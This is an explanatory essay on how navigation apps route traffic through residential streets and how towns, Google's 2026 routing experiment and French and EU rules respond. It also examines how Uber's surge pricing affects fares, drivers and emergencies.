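Fremont, California, lies between the offices of Silicon Valley and the cheaper housing beyond the hills to the north-east. In the evening, commuters drive home on Interstate 680 over a pass called the Sunol Grade. When the motorway backs up, they can take Mission Boulevard through the Mission San Jose neighbourhood and rejoin the motorway further on. Wirtschafter (2017) reported in *Driving apps like Waze are creating new traffic problems* that a teacher at the local college often spent 40 minutes covering the one mile from work to the motorway.

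Besides the change in apps, the region had added 152,000 jobs in four years but only about 28,000 homes. Cabannes reports that 86,000 of the new workers lived north or east of Fremont, and many therefore had to travel past the city to get home. Some residents blamed new building in Fremont itself, but Hans Larsen, the city's public works director, said it accounted for a very small share of the increase.

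Fremont measured its through traffic, and a city newsletter reported that about 40% of the cars on Mission Boulevard in Mission San Jose were just passing through. A study that tracked vehicles in 2019 found that 10% of the afternoon traffic that would otherwise have used the motorway was on Mission Boulevard or the parallel Paseo Padre Parkway. The figures are compatible because a small share of a motorway's traffic is a large share of a boulevard's.

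The city's engineers also checked where the apps were sending drivers at rush hour. In *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse*, Olney (2018) describes one test in which Google Maps offered a route through Fremont that would cut a 32-minute drive to 28 minutes. In another, Waze sent drivers past a high school at about three o'clock, when classes were ending.

Fremont joined Waze's data-sharing programme and used the data to decide where to act. It banned turns at six places during certain hours, sent police to enforce the bans and put up electronic signs that read "Don't Trust Your Apps". Larsen told Government Technology that cut-through commuter traffic fell by 70 to 90%. But many drivers still left the motorway and now stayed on Fremont's main streets instead of turning into the neighbourhoods. Local businesses complained that customers couldn't reach them.

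So the city slowed the main streets too. It retimed the traffic lights to cancel out any time a driver could save. Noe Veloso, a city engineer, explained the purpose of the lights to Olney: "we are going to punish you by delaying you". Larsen said that the retiming cut traffic on those streets by roughly half. The state's transport department also helped to install signals on the slip roads, so drivers who left the motorway had to queue to get back on.

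Larsen's percentages are the best before-and-after figures from any of these towns, but they come from the official who ran the programme, with no account of how the city measured them. The state's road sensors can't be used to check them, because the one on the exit to Mission Boulevard recorded only 14% of the traffic between 2014 and 2019, according to Cabannes. When Olney visited in late 2018, she found early signs that fewer drivers were cutting through, but also plenty of queues. A commuter from Livermore told her that even with the longer lights, "this way is a lot faster for me".

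Weekday traffic on Paseo Padre Parkway fell from 12,100 vehicles a day in September 2019 to 7,600 in September 2021, according to counts in the City of Fremont's *Paseo Padre Parkway Improvements Project*. Over the same period, the state finished widening the motorway and the pandemic kept office workers at home, so the 37% drop can't be attributed to the lights or the turn bans.

Slowing a street down also hurts the people who live on it. Cabannes illustrated this with a small model based on Fremont, with 20 commuters for every resident. Without any measures, 4 of the 20 commuters cut through the city, and a resident's trip takes 12 units of time. The city then adds a delay of 5 units to the local road, which is the best choice in the model when the city weighs cut-through traffic against its residents' travel times. One of those four commuters returns to the motorway, but the resident's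 trip now takes 15 units because the added delay outweighs the relief from congestion. If the city could keep out all the commuters and only them, the resident's trip would take 4 units. The numbers are invented, but the comparison explains why Leonia wanted tags instead of speed bumps.

### Tyrol keeps through traffic on the motorway

The Austrian state of Tyrol introduced restrictions similar to those Leonia had tried, and was able to keep them in place. Tyrol lies on the Brenner route between Germany and Italy, where holiday traffic regularly jams the motorway at weekends. Apps showed drivers routes around the jams through villages. In June 2019 the state began banning through traffic from leaving the motorway around Innsbruck on summer weekends, and it soon extended the bans to other districts. Police at the exits sent drivers back unless they had a destination in the area.

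Tyrol's bans met the same objection as Leonia's, on a larger scale. Germany's transport minister said they discriminated against foreign drivers and threatened legal action at European level, but Tyrol brought them back in later seasons. Unlike Leonia, Tyrol has a state government, which could regulate a whole corridor instead of pushing cars from one village to the next, and which had enough police to guard the exits. The drivers it turned back waited in the motorway queue, and most of them didn't vote in Tyrol. The case is better evidence about legal power than about traffic, because counts of cars turned back at exits don't measure how much quieter the villages became.

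### How much did the apps cause?

The most careful attempt to measure the effect of apps on real streets is Cabannes's study of the I-210 motorway, east of Pasadena in Los Angeles County, which used sensors that count passing cars. Between 2013 and 2017, the typical number of cars leaving the motorway in the evening peak rose by half at one exit and tripled at another. Google Maps commonly suggested both exits as ways around the jam. From 2014 to 2015, travel times on the local routes rose by about 20%, or roughly five minutes, while those on the motorway stayed about the same.

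Growth in traffic would explain some of this, but it should have slowed the motorway as well. Cabannes suggests that drivers could have left the motorway without speeding it up, either because new drivers took their places or because too few left to make a difference on a road that can carry around 2,000 cars an hour in each lane. He concludes that apps probably account for part of the increase and that demand alone is unlikely to explain it. That seems right, though sensor counts at an exit don't separate drivers avoiding the jam from those who live nearby.

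Tracking whole journeys solves that problem, but it doesn't show how much cut-through traffic apps caused. In Pleasanton, a city north-east of Fremont, a study found that 84% of the traffic on Laurel Creek Drive in 2016 was cutting through. But Pleasanton had been fighting cut-through traffic since at least 2000, when commuters found the same kinds of shortcut without an app. To measure the apps' effect, researchers would have to know which drivers followed an app and what they would have done without it.

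Leonia and Fremont come closest to a test of the apps' effect on traffic, because in both places the apps' routes changed quickly once the rules did, and officials saw traffic fall soon afterwards. But police were also enforcing the rules in both places, so the effect of the new routes can't be separated from the effect of enforcement. Apps very likely made these shortcuts busier, particularly the complicated ones that a stranger would never have found. However, there is no sound estimate for any of these towns of how many of the extra cars the apps sent.

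### Asking the app, changing the road

Some towns first asked the app companies for changes. Los Altos Hills, California, asked Waze to remove three roads from its map, but Waze doesn't accept such requests (Brasuell, 2017, *Cities Seeking New Weapons in the Battle Against Waze-Induced Traffic*). Google explained the policy more fully to Olney, saying that cities are free to add speed humps, lower speed limits or install traffic lights, and that Google Maps will then take the result into account.

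Changing the road itself needs no cooperation and little policing. When Leonia announced its closures, the planner Kelcie Ralph argued in the Rutgers Bloustein School's *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018) that the borough should make its streets "so slow and so much of a pain" that nobody would want to drive through. She suggested narrower streets, one-way sections and diverters (barriers that force cars to turn). Such measures work on drivers with or without an app, but they also slow residents down, and the traffic may just move to the next street. Olney reported that when one Fremont neighbourhood improved, the apps sent drivers to another. Towns were still trying this approach in October 2026, when CBS News' *Somerville hopes Neighborways will stop Boston drivers using side streets* described a city near Boston using street changes to discourage shortcuts.

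Legal limits on access can exempt residents because they depend on where a driver is going, but they are hard to enforce because an officer can't see a car's destination. Leonia, with 18 police officers, relied on tags, warnings and the apps' maps. A charge for passing through would be less strict than a ban, but it raises a question of fairness. In 2019 California's legislature voted to let San Francisco charge drivers $5 or $10 to use the winding part of Lombard Street, where tourists were causing long queues. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought the road should be open to people whether or not they could pay.

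### False reports and shared data

A resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, sent Waze fake accident reports like those Macfarlane described, and news reports suggested that residents of Los Angeles were banding together to do the same. Waze said that this didn't work for long, because a report disappears if other users don't confirm it, and reports from experienced users count for more than those from new ones. The trick works least well on streets full of Waze users, where residents need it most, because dozens of phones soon move through the supposed crash at normal speed. If it does work, it sends the cars down somebody else's street and misleads drivers about a danger that doesn't exist.

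Local governments can also send Waze accurate reports through official data-sharing. Los Angeles County began exchanging information with Waze in October 2014. The company supplied live data on crashes and other hazards, and the county supplied planned closures and roadworks. By late 2018, Waze had more than 800 partners in its programme. Data-sharing gave Fremont a detailed view of where drivers were going and a quick way to update the app when the city changed a rule. Larsen said that Waze acknowledged such changes immediately. But the programme is voluntary and doesn't oblige Waze to send fewer cars anywhere, so Fremont still had to ban the turns itself.

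### Rules for the apps themselves

France has gone further than the United States by regulating the apps directly. Drivers there use local roads to avoid jams on the A7 near Lyon, the A62 near Bordeaux and the N118 south-west of Paris. Towns can make some streets residents-only, but the process is slow and covers only certain roads. According to Cabannes, this is why Parliament decided in 2021 to regulate the apps. Under the 2021 climate law and a decree of August 2022, a navigation service must not exclusively favour heavy use of secondary roads not meant for intensive through traffic. It must also rank the routes it suggests by environmental impact.

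This duty applies to the app, not the driver, who may still take any open road. The word "exclusively" also weakens it, because an app that shows the main road alongside the shortcut can argue that it has complied, even if most people choose the shortcut. To prove otherwise, a town would need to know how many drivers the app had sent down a street. Cabannes says France has also passed a rule asking navigation apps to share traffic data, but he expects privacy concerns to limit what they share. The duty to rank routes by environmental impact may not help residents much either, since a shortcut through a village can use less fuel than a longer route around it.

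The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2022/670, which has applied since January 2025, requires road authorities and operators to share the digital data they hold on matters such as closures, access restrictions and traffic conditions. They must make it available in a standard format through an access point in each country. Member states are responsible for checking compliance. The regulation gives towns a better way to get valid restrictions into every app, including the smaller ones that have no partnership programme. It does very little for a town with a quiet street that is legally open to everyone, because it sets no limit on how many drivers an app may send there.

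## Can a navigation app route for the whole network?

Engineers could make a navigation app account for other drivers without a new kind of software, by raising the travel time that its route search uses for busy roads. In theory, the added time for each road should be *f* × *t*′(*f*), where *f* is the traffic flow and *t*(*f*) is the travel time at that flow. This is the total delay that one more car causes to the others. If every driver followed the app, traffic would settle at the system optimum. In practice, the added time is hard to estimate for thousands of streets at once, and drivers can ignore the advice.

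Google Research tried a much cruder version in 10 US cities. *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions* (*Nature Cities*, 2026) reports the results. Arora and Kreidieh describe the work as the first large-scale study of using navigation apps to improve traffic on real roads. Their collaborators included Bayen and Cabannes, who had used models to show some of the ways apps can make traffic worse.

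### What Google changed

In each city, the researchers picked roughly 100 road segments with recurring bottlenecks or heavy peak traffic. The cities included Seattle, Salt Lake City, Chicago, Los Angeles and Atlanta, according to Roepel's *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route* (2026). Google Maps then penalised those segments when choosing routes, but diverted a trip only if another route took about as long and used similar types of road.

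Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes and another main road takes 20 and a half. If the app adds a one-minute surcharge to the motorway, it picks the other road and the driver loses 30 seconds. A driver whose only alternative takes 25 minutes stays on the motorway. The app therefore never picks a detour that it estimates will delay the driver by more than the surcharge.

During the six-month test, Google changed its recommendations for under 2% of the trips it observed. It moved some cars off roads where they were probably causing a lot of delay and measured what happened, but didn't try to calculate the best traffic pattern for a whole city.

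### Why whole cities switched together

On a congested road, testing a new routing rule by applying it to a random half of trips and comparing them with the other half gives the wrong answer, because the rule also changes the other half's journey times. On Pigou's two roads, every driver initially takes an hour. If an experiment diverted a random half of them to the wide road, those drivers would still take an hour, while those left on the narrow road would take 30 minutes. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the diversion doubles a driver's journey time, when it actually leaves the diverted drivers' time unchanged and saves the others half an hour each.

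The comparison fails because the treatment also changes conditions for the drivers who didn't get it. *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in any service where demand and supply fluctuate. The usual remedy is a switchback experiment, which switches everybody between the old and new versions from one period to the next. Google alternated the two versions of its routing by day, across each whole city. On Pigou's roads, that design would correctly compare an average of 60 minutes on ordinary days with 45 on treatment days.

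Alternating also protects against mistaking a quiet month for an improvement. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) tested this on internet traffic, using data from a period when nothing had changed. Before-and-after comparisons wrongly detected an effect in most of the measures, while switchback designs detected none. Fremont's figures for its traffic lights and turn bans are before-and-after comparisons, so Google's evidence is much stronger than the towns'.

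### What happened to speeds and fuel

On the targeted segments, speeds rose by a median of around 2%, and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5 to 1.0%. Across the much larger set of segments that either lost or gained traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. Roepel reports that travel times fell by 0.7%, which is about 13 seconds on a half-hour drive.

Changing fewer than 2% of a city's trips could raise speeds because all of those trips came off the same 100 or so segments. By the 1964 formula, a road running at capacity has to lose about 4% of its cars for speeds to rise by 2%, and the changed trips could easily make up that share of the traffic on those segments.

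The estimates come from a hierarchical Bayesian model, which gives a range of probable values for each effect and lets the estimate for one city or hour draw on data from others. The ranges were wider for all affected segments than for the targeted ones, though Arora and Kreidieh say the results were still positive, particularly at peak times. They call the improvements statistically significant, but their headline figures combine the cities, so readers can't tell from them whether Chicago gained as much as Salt Lake City. Sharing data between cities makes noisy estimates steadier, but it also pulls them towards each other, so a city where the diversion failed would look less unusual than it was.

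The fuel results need more caution than the speed results because the researchers estimated fuel use instead of measuring it. A lower rate of fuel use on each segment also doesn't guarantee lower total use, since a diverted driver may travel further. Arora and Kreidieh put the potential saving at thousands of tons of CO2-equivalent per city per year, while Roepel gives about 1,000 tons per city. Both figures are projections of what the routing could save if Google kept using it.

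Even so, the experiment fills the largest gap in the Salt Lake City simulation by Arora and colleagues, which gave no travel times for drivers who kept their routes. In the experiment, speeds on road segments went up, which matters to everyone driving on them, including people without the app.

### Which roads took the extra cars

In Atlanta, traffic moved off the central highway and onto more roads, mostly around the edge of the region. A few very busy segments lost cars, and a larger number each gained a few. Arora and Kreidieh report that the outer roads maintained higher average speeds even with the extra traffic.

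The preference for similar types of road should have kept most motorway traffic out of residential streets in this test, whereas the shortcuts through Leonia took drivers from an interstate onto residential streets. But the published outcomes are speeds, travel times and fuel, and good speeds on the receiving roads don't show whether anyone minded the traffic. To judge the effect on residents, a city would need traffic counts for each street that gained cars, and the number of homes, schools and crossings on it.

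### How much could fuller coordination save?

Ten years before Google's test, Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, modelled what would happen if every driver gave some weight to the delay they caused. Each driver in the model chooses a route by adding up this cost for every road:

perceived cost = *t*(*f*) + *λ* × *f* × *t*′(*f*)

The weight *λ* runs from 0 to 1. At 0, drivers consider only their own travel time and traffic settles at user equilibrium. At 1, they count other people's delay as fully as their own, which produces the system optimum.

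Small weights achieve much of the possible saving. On a Braess network with 100 cars, the average trip takes 3.75 minutes at equilibrium and 3.5 at the optimum. Setting *λ* to 0.1 reduces the average to about 3.65 minutes, which is nearly 40% of the possible saving, and setting it to 0.5 reaches the optimum. Small weights work because many drivers have two routes that take almost equally long, so a slight concern for others is enough to change their choice. Google aimed for the same kind of saving by diverting trips only to routes with similar times.

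Çolak and colleagues then applied the model to the morning peak in Boston, the San Francisco Bay Area, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto, using billions of mobile phone records to work out where people were travelling. Selfish routing caused 15 to 30% of the minutes lost to congestion, adding 2.1 minutes to the average commute in Lisbon and 2.6 in Rio. In all five cities, modest values of *λ* recovered much of this time, and the more congested cities gained the most.

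These figures are closer to an upper bound than a forecast. Every driver in the model takes part, whereas Google changed a small fraction of trips. The model also overestimated travel times relative to those from an online map provider. Çolak and colleagues interpret this as a sign that real drivers are already between equilibrium and optimum, which would leave less time to save.

The easiest criticism of both studies is that the savings are small. Çolak and colleagues, quoted in The Register's *Big data boffins crunch GPS traces*, concede that the average saving of 1 to 3 minutes is smaller than the normal variation from weather, events and traffic lights. Google's 0.35% would save about six seconds on a half-hour drive, which no driver would notice. Over a million such drives, that comes to about 1,750 hours, though people can reasonably doubt whether a million unnoticed savings are worth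 as much as that total suggests.

Google surcharged only about 100 segments per city, so a larger intervention would probably save more. It would not save proportionally more, because the first trips to divert are those with a nearly equal alternative, and each further gain requires longer detours. In the five-city model, more drivers gained than lost, and tens of thousands of vehicles could save 10 minutes, but these savings required some drivers to give up time.

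### Each car's fuel or the network's

Minimising fuel use instead of travel time doesn't by itself mean that an app routes for the whole network. Since 2021, Google Maps has favoured routes that reduce the user's own emissions, as the University of Minnesota's *Reducing emissions and increasing efficiency through vehicle design, connectivity, and routing* explains. This individual eco-routing can lead to opposite results from network eco-routing, which would minimise the total emissions of all cars.

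Suppose 100 drivers choose between a motorway, where each car always burns 10 units of fuel, and a shorter road, where each car burns 5 units plus one more for every 20 cars on it. If drivers who want the fastest route happen to split evenly, the 50 on the short road burn 7.5 units each, and the average over both roads is 8.75. If all the drivers then switch to eco-routing, they move to the short road for as long as it uses less fuel than the motorway, until all 100 are on it and burning 10 units each. Total consumption rises by 14%, even though every driver followed the advice to save fuel.

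*How Does Eco-Routing Affect Total System Emissions?* (Cotta Antúnez and Levin, 2022) proved that this kind of Braess paradox exists, then found increases in fuel use and emissions on some real city networks. Its model mixes drivers who minimise fuel with drivers who minimise time. Levin has since worked on an alternative that gives each road a marginal cost in emissions, which counts what one more car emits and how much it raises other cars' emissions. The University of Minnesota's *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance* says this method is guaranteed to find the best routes for the network if the marginal costs are right. These costs are hard to calculate in live traffic, so Levin's team is developing an approximation. In a simulation of Bologna, his system-wide routing cut emissions by 6 to 13%.

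The paradox doesn't happen everywhere. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth*, modelled commuting in six US cities, with drivers who each minimised a mixture of their own time and carbon. Emissions fell in all six. When carbon had nine times the weight of time, emissions at 2025 population levels fell by 8.4% in San Francisco and by between 2.5 and 3.4% in the others. But the average San Francisco trip grew from 23.3 minutes to 26.5. The trade-off was much better in Dallas, where carbon fell by 3% and travel time rose by 1.6%.

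Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the road networks and fuel formulas. Shi and colleagues use a simple curve relating fuel to speed, and in their analysis the savings come mainly from driving shorter distances, which can outweigh the extra fuel used in slower traffic. Individual eco-routing therefore often reduces total fuel use, but not always. An app company could find out where it doesn't by running a switchback test like Google's that measures total fuel use.

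### Will new drivers fill the space?

Induced demand is the extra driving people do because driving has become quicker or easier. When a motorway speeds up, someone who used to leave at six to avoid the queue may start leaving at eight, and someone else may drive instead of taking the bus. The added traffic cancels part of the time saved, and sometimes most of it. People usually make this argument about new roads, but it applies to any measure that frees space on a busy road, including better routing.

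Google's experiment was poorly suited to detecting whether better traffic leads people to drive more. The routing changed from one day to the next, so nobody could plan around the faster days. Anyone who drove more because traffic seemed slightly better overall would have done so on treatment and control days alike, so the extra trips would have cancelled out in the comparison. The models don't test for this either, because Çolak and colleagues change only the routes, and Shi and colleagues tie the number of trips to population, regardless of traffic. Shi and colleagues' model predicts that widening 0.46% of road links would cut travel time by 28%, which would surely tempt more people to drive.

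Induced demand is a minor worry when the routing saves only a few seconds. It becomes serious if apps make the routing permanent and strong enough to save several minutes. Extra trips still have some value to the people who take them, so the effort wouldn't be wasted, but those trips could cancel out the claimed cut in emissions. A road charge would discourage the extra driving, but a surcharge used only in the route search cannot, because drivers don't pay it.

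### Who agrees to the detour?

When a navigation app stops minimising each user's travel time and sends some people on slower routes to benefit others, those people have a reason to want to know. Smith makes this complaint in the title of *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), published on the conservative site RedState. In their account of the test, Arora and Kreidieh do not mention any notice to drivers or agreement with the cities.

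In Google's defence, the alternatives had similar travel times, and Roepel notes that users could still choose another route. Drivers already accept small errors in arrival times, and some of those diverted may have gained overall if diverting other cars eased bottlenecks elsewhere on their trips. But drivers can be free to choose a route without knowing that the order of the list has changed, or why. Arora and Kreidieh say that the gains benefit "all road users", and reporting the journey times of diverted drivers separately would show whether that includes them.

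Drivers might accept slower routes if an app openly asks them to. Vosough and Roncoli (2024), in *Achieving social routing via navigation apps*, studied whether drivers in Amsterdam and Helsinki would take a slower route for a stated purpose, such as avoiding homes, avoiding school zones or cutting emissions. In the survey, drivers imagined a 20-minute trip and chose to give up either no time or up to 2, 5 or 8 minutes. They were willing to give up more time when offered incentives, whatever the purpose. In an earlier survey that the paper reviews, 80% of people would accept a detour that added 10% to the fastest time, but acceptance fell sharply once the detour added more than 30%.

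Vosough and Roncoli found significant differences between drivers' answers to their survey and their data on real choices. In a US study of actual trips that they cite, 42% of drivers followed advice to switch routes when the difference in time was small, and 39% when it was large. Google would need far fewer volunteers than that to divert 2% of trips. Competition is a harder problem, because drivers who learn that one company is asking them to wait for others can switch to the app of a company that isn't. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep the detours small or not disclose them.

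Choosing the segments also takes some authority. Google chose them for congestion, but the same surcharge could protect a steep street or a school. A surcharge could have given Leonia most of what it wanted without tags or police, since through traffic would have avoided the surcharged streets, while residents, who can't avoid their own street, would still have driven home. Google had advised cities to change the road, after which the map would be updated to match. The experiment shows that the company can also steer traffic away from chosen segments without any change to the road.

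The diverted cars would use other roads, and drivers on other apps would keep coming. If Leonia could request a surcharge, so could Englewood and Fort Lee, and someone would have to decide between them. A state transport department has a legal duty to weigh such claims, and a court can overturn its decision, as Leonia discovered. A company adjusting its own route search has no such duty and faces no such review unless a government imposes them.

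## What does surge pricing achieve, and where does it fail?

Surge pricing costs riders real money, unlike the surcharges in Google's route search. Platforms use it to discourage some requests and attract more drivers when cars are scarce.

### From a shortage to a higher fare

*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2020) describes how Uber set fares in Houston in the spring of 2017. Uber divided the city into hexagons about 400 metres across. Every two minutes, its software set a new multiplier for each hexagon by comparing the number of available drivers with the number of people opening the app. The comparison also included nearby hexagons and the previous few minutes. At a multiplier of 1.5, a trip that normally cost $12 cost $18. Uber keeps the exact formula secret, though outsiders have audited the prices it produces.

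About 78% of the people who opened the app saw no surge, and multipliers above 3 were rare. Counting people who open the app lets the platform adjust the price before a queue of requests forms. But people can change both this count and the count of available cars, and some drivers have logged off together to make cars look scarce.

Most passengers in Houston either paid the surge fare or gave up, and few kept the app open to wait for a lower one. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018), in a study that Uber published, estimated that being able to see surge prices on the app's map explained 10 to 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. But a surge can end before a distant driver arrives. In Houston, the current multiplier was little help in predicting unexpected changes more than ten minutes ahead.

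### Why a multiplier favours long trips

Platforms originally applied the surge multiplier to both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) showed that this can give drivers a reason to refuse short trips. Suppose a driver normally earns 60 cents a minute while on a trip. During a surge, the platform can either double that rate or add $12 to every trip.

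| | 10-minute trip | 30-minute trip |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pay | $6 | $18 |
| Pay with a multiplier of 2 | $12 | $36 |
| Pay with $12 added | $18 | $30 |

Both methods pay out $48 for one trip of each length. Suppose the surge is about to end. With the multiplier, a driver who takes the long trip earns $36 in the next half hour. A driver who takes the short trip earns $12, then at most $12 more from 20 minutes of normal trips, or $24 at most. A driver may therefore earn more by refusing the short trip and hoping for a long one. With the added sum, both drivers earn $30.

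If the surge lasts all evening, the multiplier works better than the added sum. With the multiplier, three short trips in a row pay $36, the same as one long trip. With the added sum, the short trips pay $54 and the long trip pays $30, so drivers have a reason to refuse the long trip. Garg and Nazerzadeh found that surges were usually short and infrequent, which favours the added sum.

Their data covered about 500,000 trips in early 2017 on RideAustin, a nonprofit platform in Texas. For each trip, they estimated how accepting it changed the driver's earnings over the next 90 minutes. RideAustin's surge multiplier undervalued short trips, and paying surge as an added sum corrected this in simulation. RideAustin never paid drivers that way, so the simulation assumes drivers would have behaved the same if it had.

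When drivers refuse trips, passengers wait longer and less selective drivers get the trips that others turned down. Platforms often hid the destination until pickup, but some drivers phoned ahead to ask, or cancelled when they arrived.

Nazerzadeh worked at Uber, and the theory informed the company's move from multipliers, shown on drivers' maps with labels like "1.6x", to added amounts, shown with labels like "$7.8". Uber now shows drivers a multiplier, an added amount or a single upfront fare that includes the surge, depending on the city. The upfront fare is a form of dynamic pay, where an algorithm sets the driver's pay for each trip.

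### The wild goose chase

A street taxi picks up people it passes, but a ride-hailing driver has to reach the passenger first. The fewer idle cars there are, the further away the nearest one is likely to be. *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017) showed that this can make a busy market collapse, because drivers spend so long travelling to distant pickups that they complete fewer trips just when more people want one.

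The number of trips that drivers can complete each minute is:

trips = (drivers − idle drivers) / (trip time + pickup time)

Suppose a district has 100 drivers, each trip takes 15 minutes, and pickup time doubles whenever the number of idle drivers falls to a quarter of what it was.

| Idle drivers | Pickup time | Busy drivers | Completed trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.5 minutes | 36 | 123 |
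| 16 | 5 minutes | 84 | 252 |
| 4 | 10 minutes | 96 | 230 |
| 1 | 20 minutes | 99 | 170 |

When the number of idle drivers falls from 64 to 16, the number of trips doubles, because drivers who were waiting now have passengers. A further drop to 1 puts another 15 drivers to work, but each pickup takes 15 minutes longer and trips fall by a third.

Suppose that at the normal fare, 400 people an hour would order a car that came in 5 minutes, but only 170 would order one that took 20. The market can get stuck in the bottom row, with 170 trips an hour. If the platform then raises the fare, only 130 people an hour will still order with a 20-minute wait. Drivers now finish trips faster than new requests arrive, so idle cars build up and pickups get shorter, which brings some passengers back. If 252 people an hour will pay the higher fare for a 5-minute pickup, the market can settle at 252 trips an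 hour, nearly 50% more than before with the same 100 drivers.

Higher fares may also keep drivers at work. In the bottom row, a driver completes 1.7 trips an hour instead of 2.5, so some drivers will go home, creating a feedback loop that makes the shortage worse.

Castillo and colleagues tested the theory on Uber trips in Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017. Pickup times, cancellations and the share of passengers left without a car all rose steeply when the number of idle drivers fell below a threshold, which they estimated at one for every two to four drivers on the way to a pickup. One of the researchers, Knoepfle, worked for Uber, but the prediction was specific enough that the data could have contradicted it.

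A platform could also prevent these chases by charging one high fare all week. In a simulation based on the Manhattan data, the best single fare was as high as the 92nd percentile of surge-pricing fares, so passengers in quiet hours would pay much more. The platform could instead refuse long pickups and make passengers queue. Didi, China's largest platform, dropped surge pricing and adopted queues. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, the published version of the wild goose chase paper, found that some changes to matching also solve the problem, but that surge pricing performs better.

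### A concert and a broken algorithm

At 1:24 a.m. on 1 January 2015, a technical fault switched off Uber's surge pricing across New York City for 26 minutes. Fares around Madison Square Garden dropped from 2.7 times the standard level to the standard level. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* (Hall, Kendrick and Nosko) compares this outage with the end of a sold-out Ariana Grande concert in the same area in March 2015, when surge pricing was working.

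After the concert, the number of people opening the app quadrupled. Fares ranged from 1 to 1.8 times the standard, and the number of drivers in the area as much as doubled. The share of requests that ended in a trip did not fall, and the average wait was 2.6 minutes. During the New Year outage, at most 25% of requests ended in a trip and the wait peaked at eight minutes, according to Kokalitcheva (2015), in *Uber’s surge pricing is good for you, Uber study says*.

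The outage is better evidence than a comparison of ordinary busy and quiet nights because the fault was unrelated to demand. But these are only two events, and Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber. Nosko, an academic, took no payment from the company but relied on its data and its staff's help. The team chose the concert because it resembled New Year's Eve, but the concert's lower multipliers suggest a milder shortage.

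Hall and colleagues concede that drivers may have gone to the concert because they expected a crowd, whatever the fare. The fault also stopped Uber from recording how many drivers were working during the outage, so nobody can tell whether drivers left. The outage probably exaggerates how badly a city would do without surge pricing, because a sudden 63% price cut attracts riders who have been waiting for fares to fall.

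The completion rate is also a proxy metric that makes surge pricing look more successful than it is. It covers only people who request a ride, so it leaves out anyone who sees a fare of 1.8 times the usual level and closes the app. Hall and colleagues argue that these people valued the trip less or had better alternatives. Many probably did, but others may just have had less money.

### Who gains and who loses

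*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo 2025), the final version of the Houston study, estimates what would happen if Uber had to charge the same multiplier everywhere and at all times, but could choose how high to set it. Compared with that, surge pricing is worth $3.57 to passengers for every $100 of fares, while costing drivers 98 cents and Uber 50 cents in current profits. Passengers at every income level gain, which gives some reassurance about poorer passengers.

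Castillo's 2020 draft explains why surge pricing leaves drivers worse off. Surge pricing saves time for both sides, but passengers are often in a hurry and value the time more. It also gives scarce cars to the passengers who will pay most, while drivers care much less about which passenger they get. Finally, without surge pricing, Uber would need a higher average fare to avoid "wild goose chases", in which drivers travel far to reach each passenger. Passengers benefit from the lower average fare, and drivers bear much of the cost. Uber may accept a lower profit now because satisfied passengers are more likely to return.

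Drivers who work long hours lose the most, especially women. UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing’s Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* summarises a study of two Chinese cities. The study found that surge pricing can raise drivers' income overall, but part-time drivers gain most and full-time drivers least. The studies differ on whether drivers as a group gain, but agree that the people who depend most on the work do worst.

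The direction of Castillo's results is more certain than their size. The 2020 draft put passengers' gain at $5.25 per $100 and drivers' loss at $1.81. Uber had no large competitor in Houston at the time, so the estimates may not apply where passengers and drivers can switch to another app.

### Surge pricing in an emergency

On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and people rushed to leave the area. Uber's fares rose to four times their normal level, with a minimum of 100 Australian dollars, according to reports that KQED cited. The company's Sydney office first defended the increase on Twitter as a way to bring in more drivers. After an outcry, it offered free rides and refunds, as CNNMoney (2014) reported the same day.

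Curran (2014) explained in *An Apology*, a statement on Uber's website, that the surge had started automatically as requests rose. Curran called the failure to stop it immediately "the wrong decision" and promised a global policy for emergencies.

The software had worked as designed. It compared the number of people opening the app with the number of available drivers, and those numbers can look much the same during a hostage crisis as at the end of a concert. But the usual case for surge pricing is much weaker in a crisis. Higher fares were attracting drivers towards a gunman and giving cars to the people who would pay most rather than those in most danger.

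Uber continued to rely on staff to notice emergencies. HuffPost reported that after the London Bridge attack in June 2017, fares more than doubled in many cases and seemed to stay high for up to two hours. Uber told International Business Times that it had turned off surge pricing near the bridge as soon as staff heard about the attack from the BBC, and across central London at around 11:40 p.m. *London Bridge Attack* (Elvidge, 2017), the company's statement, said that rides from around the affected area would be free.

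Refunds reversed the charge, but they couldn't help anyone who had seen the fare and decided to walk. After another attack, at Parsons Green station in London that September, International Business Times reported that Uber said it usually turned surge pricing off within minutes of learning what had happened. Riders could still face higher fares until staff learned of an attack.

### Turning surge off at JFK

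On 28 January 2017, people protested at New York's JFK airport against President Trump's order blocking some Middle Eastern travellers and refugees. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents many immigrant drivers, called on taxi drivers to stop work at the airport from 6 to 7 p.m. At 7:36 p.m., Uber announced on Twitter that it had turned off surge pricing there.

Critics accused Uber of strike-breaking, and #DeleteUber became one of Twitter's top trends. Morris (2017) reported in *Uber Responds to Rage over Alleged ‘Strikebreaking’ During Immigration Protests* that Uber replied it had wanted to avoid profiting from the protest. Uber's earlier announcement came after the stoppage had ended, and restrictions on the airport train had left some protesters relying on Uber to get to the airport. High fares would probably have angered people too.

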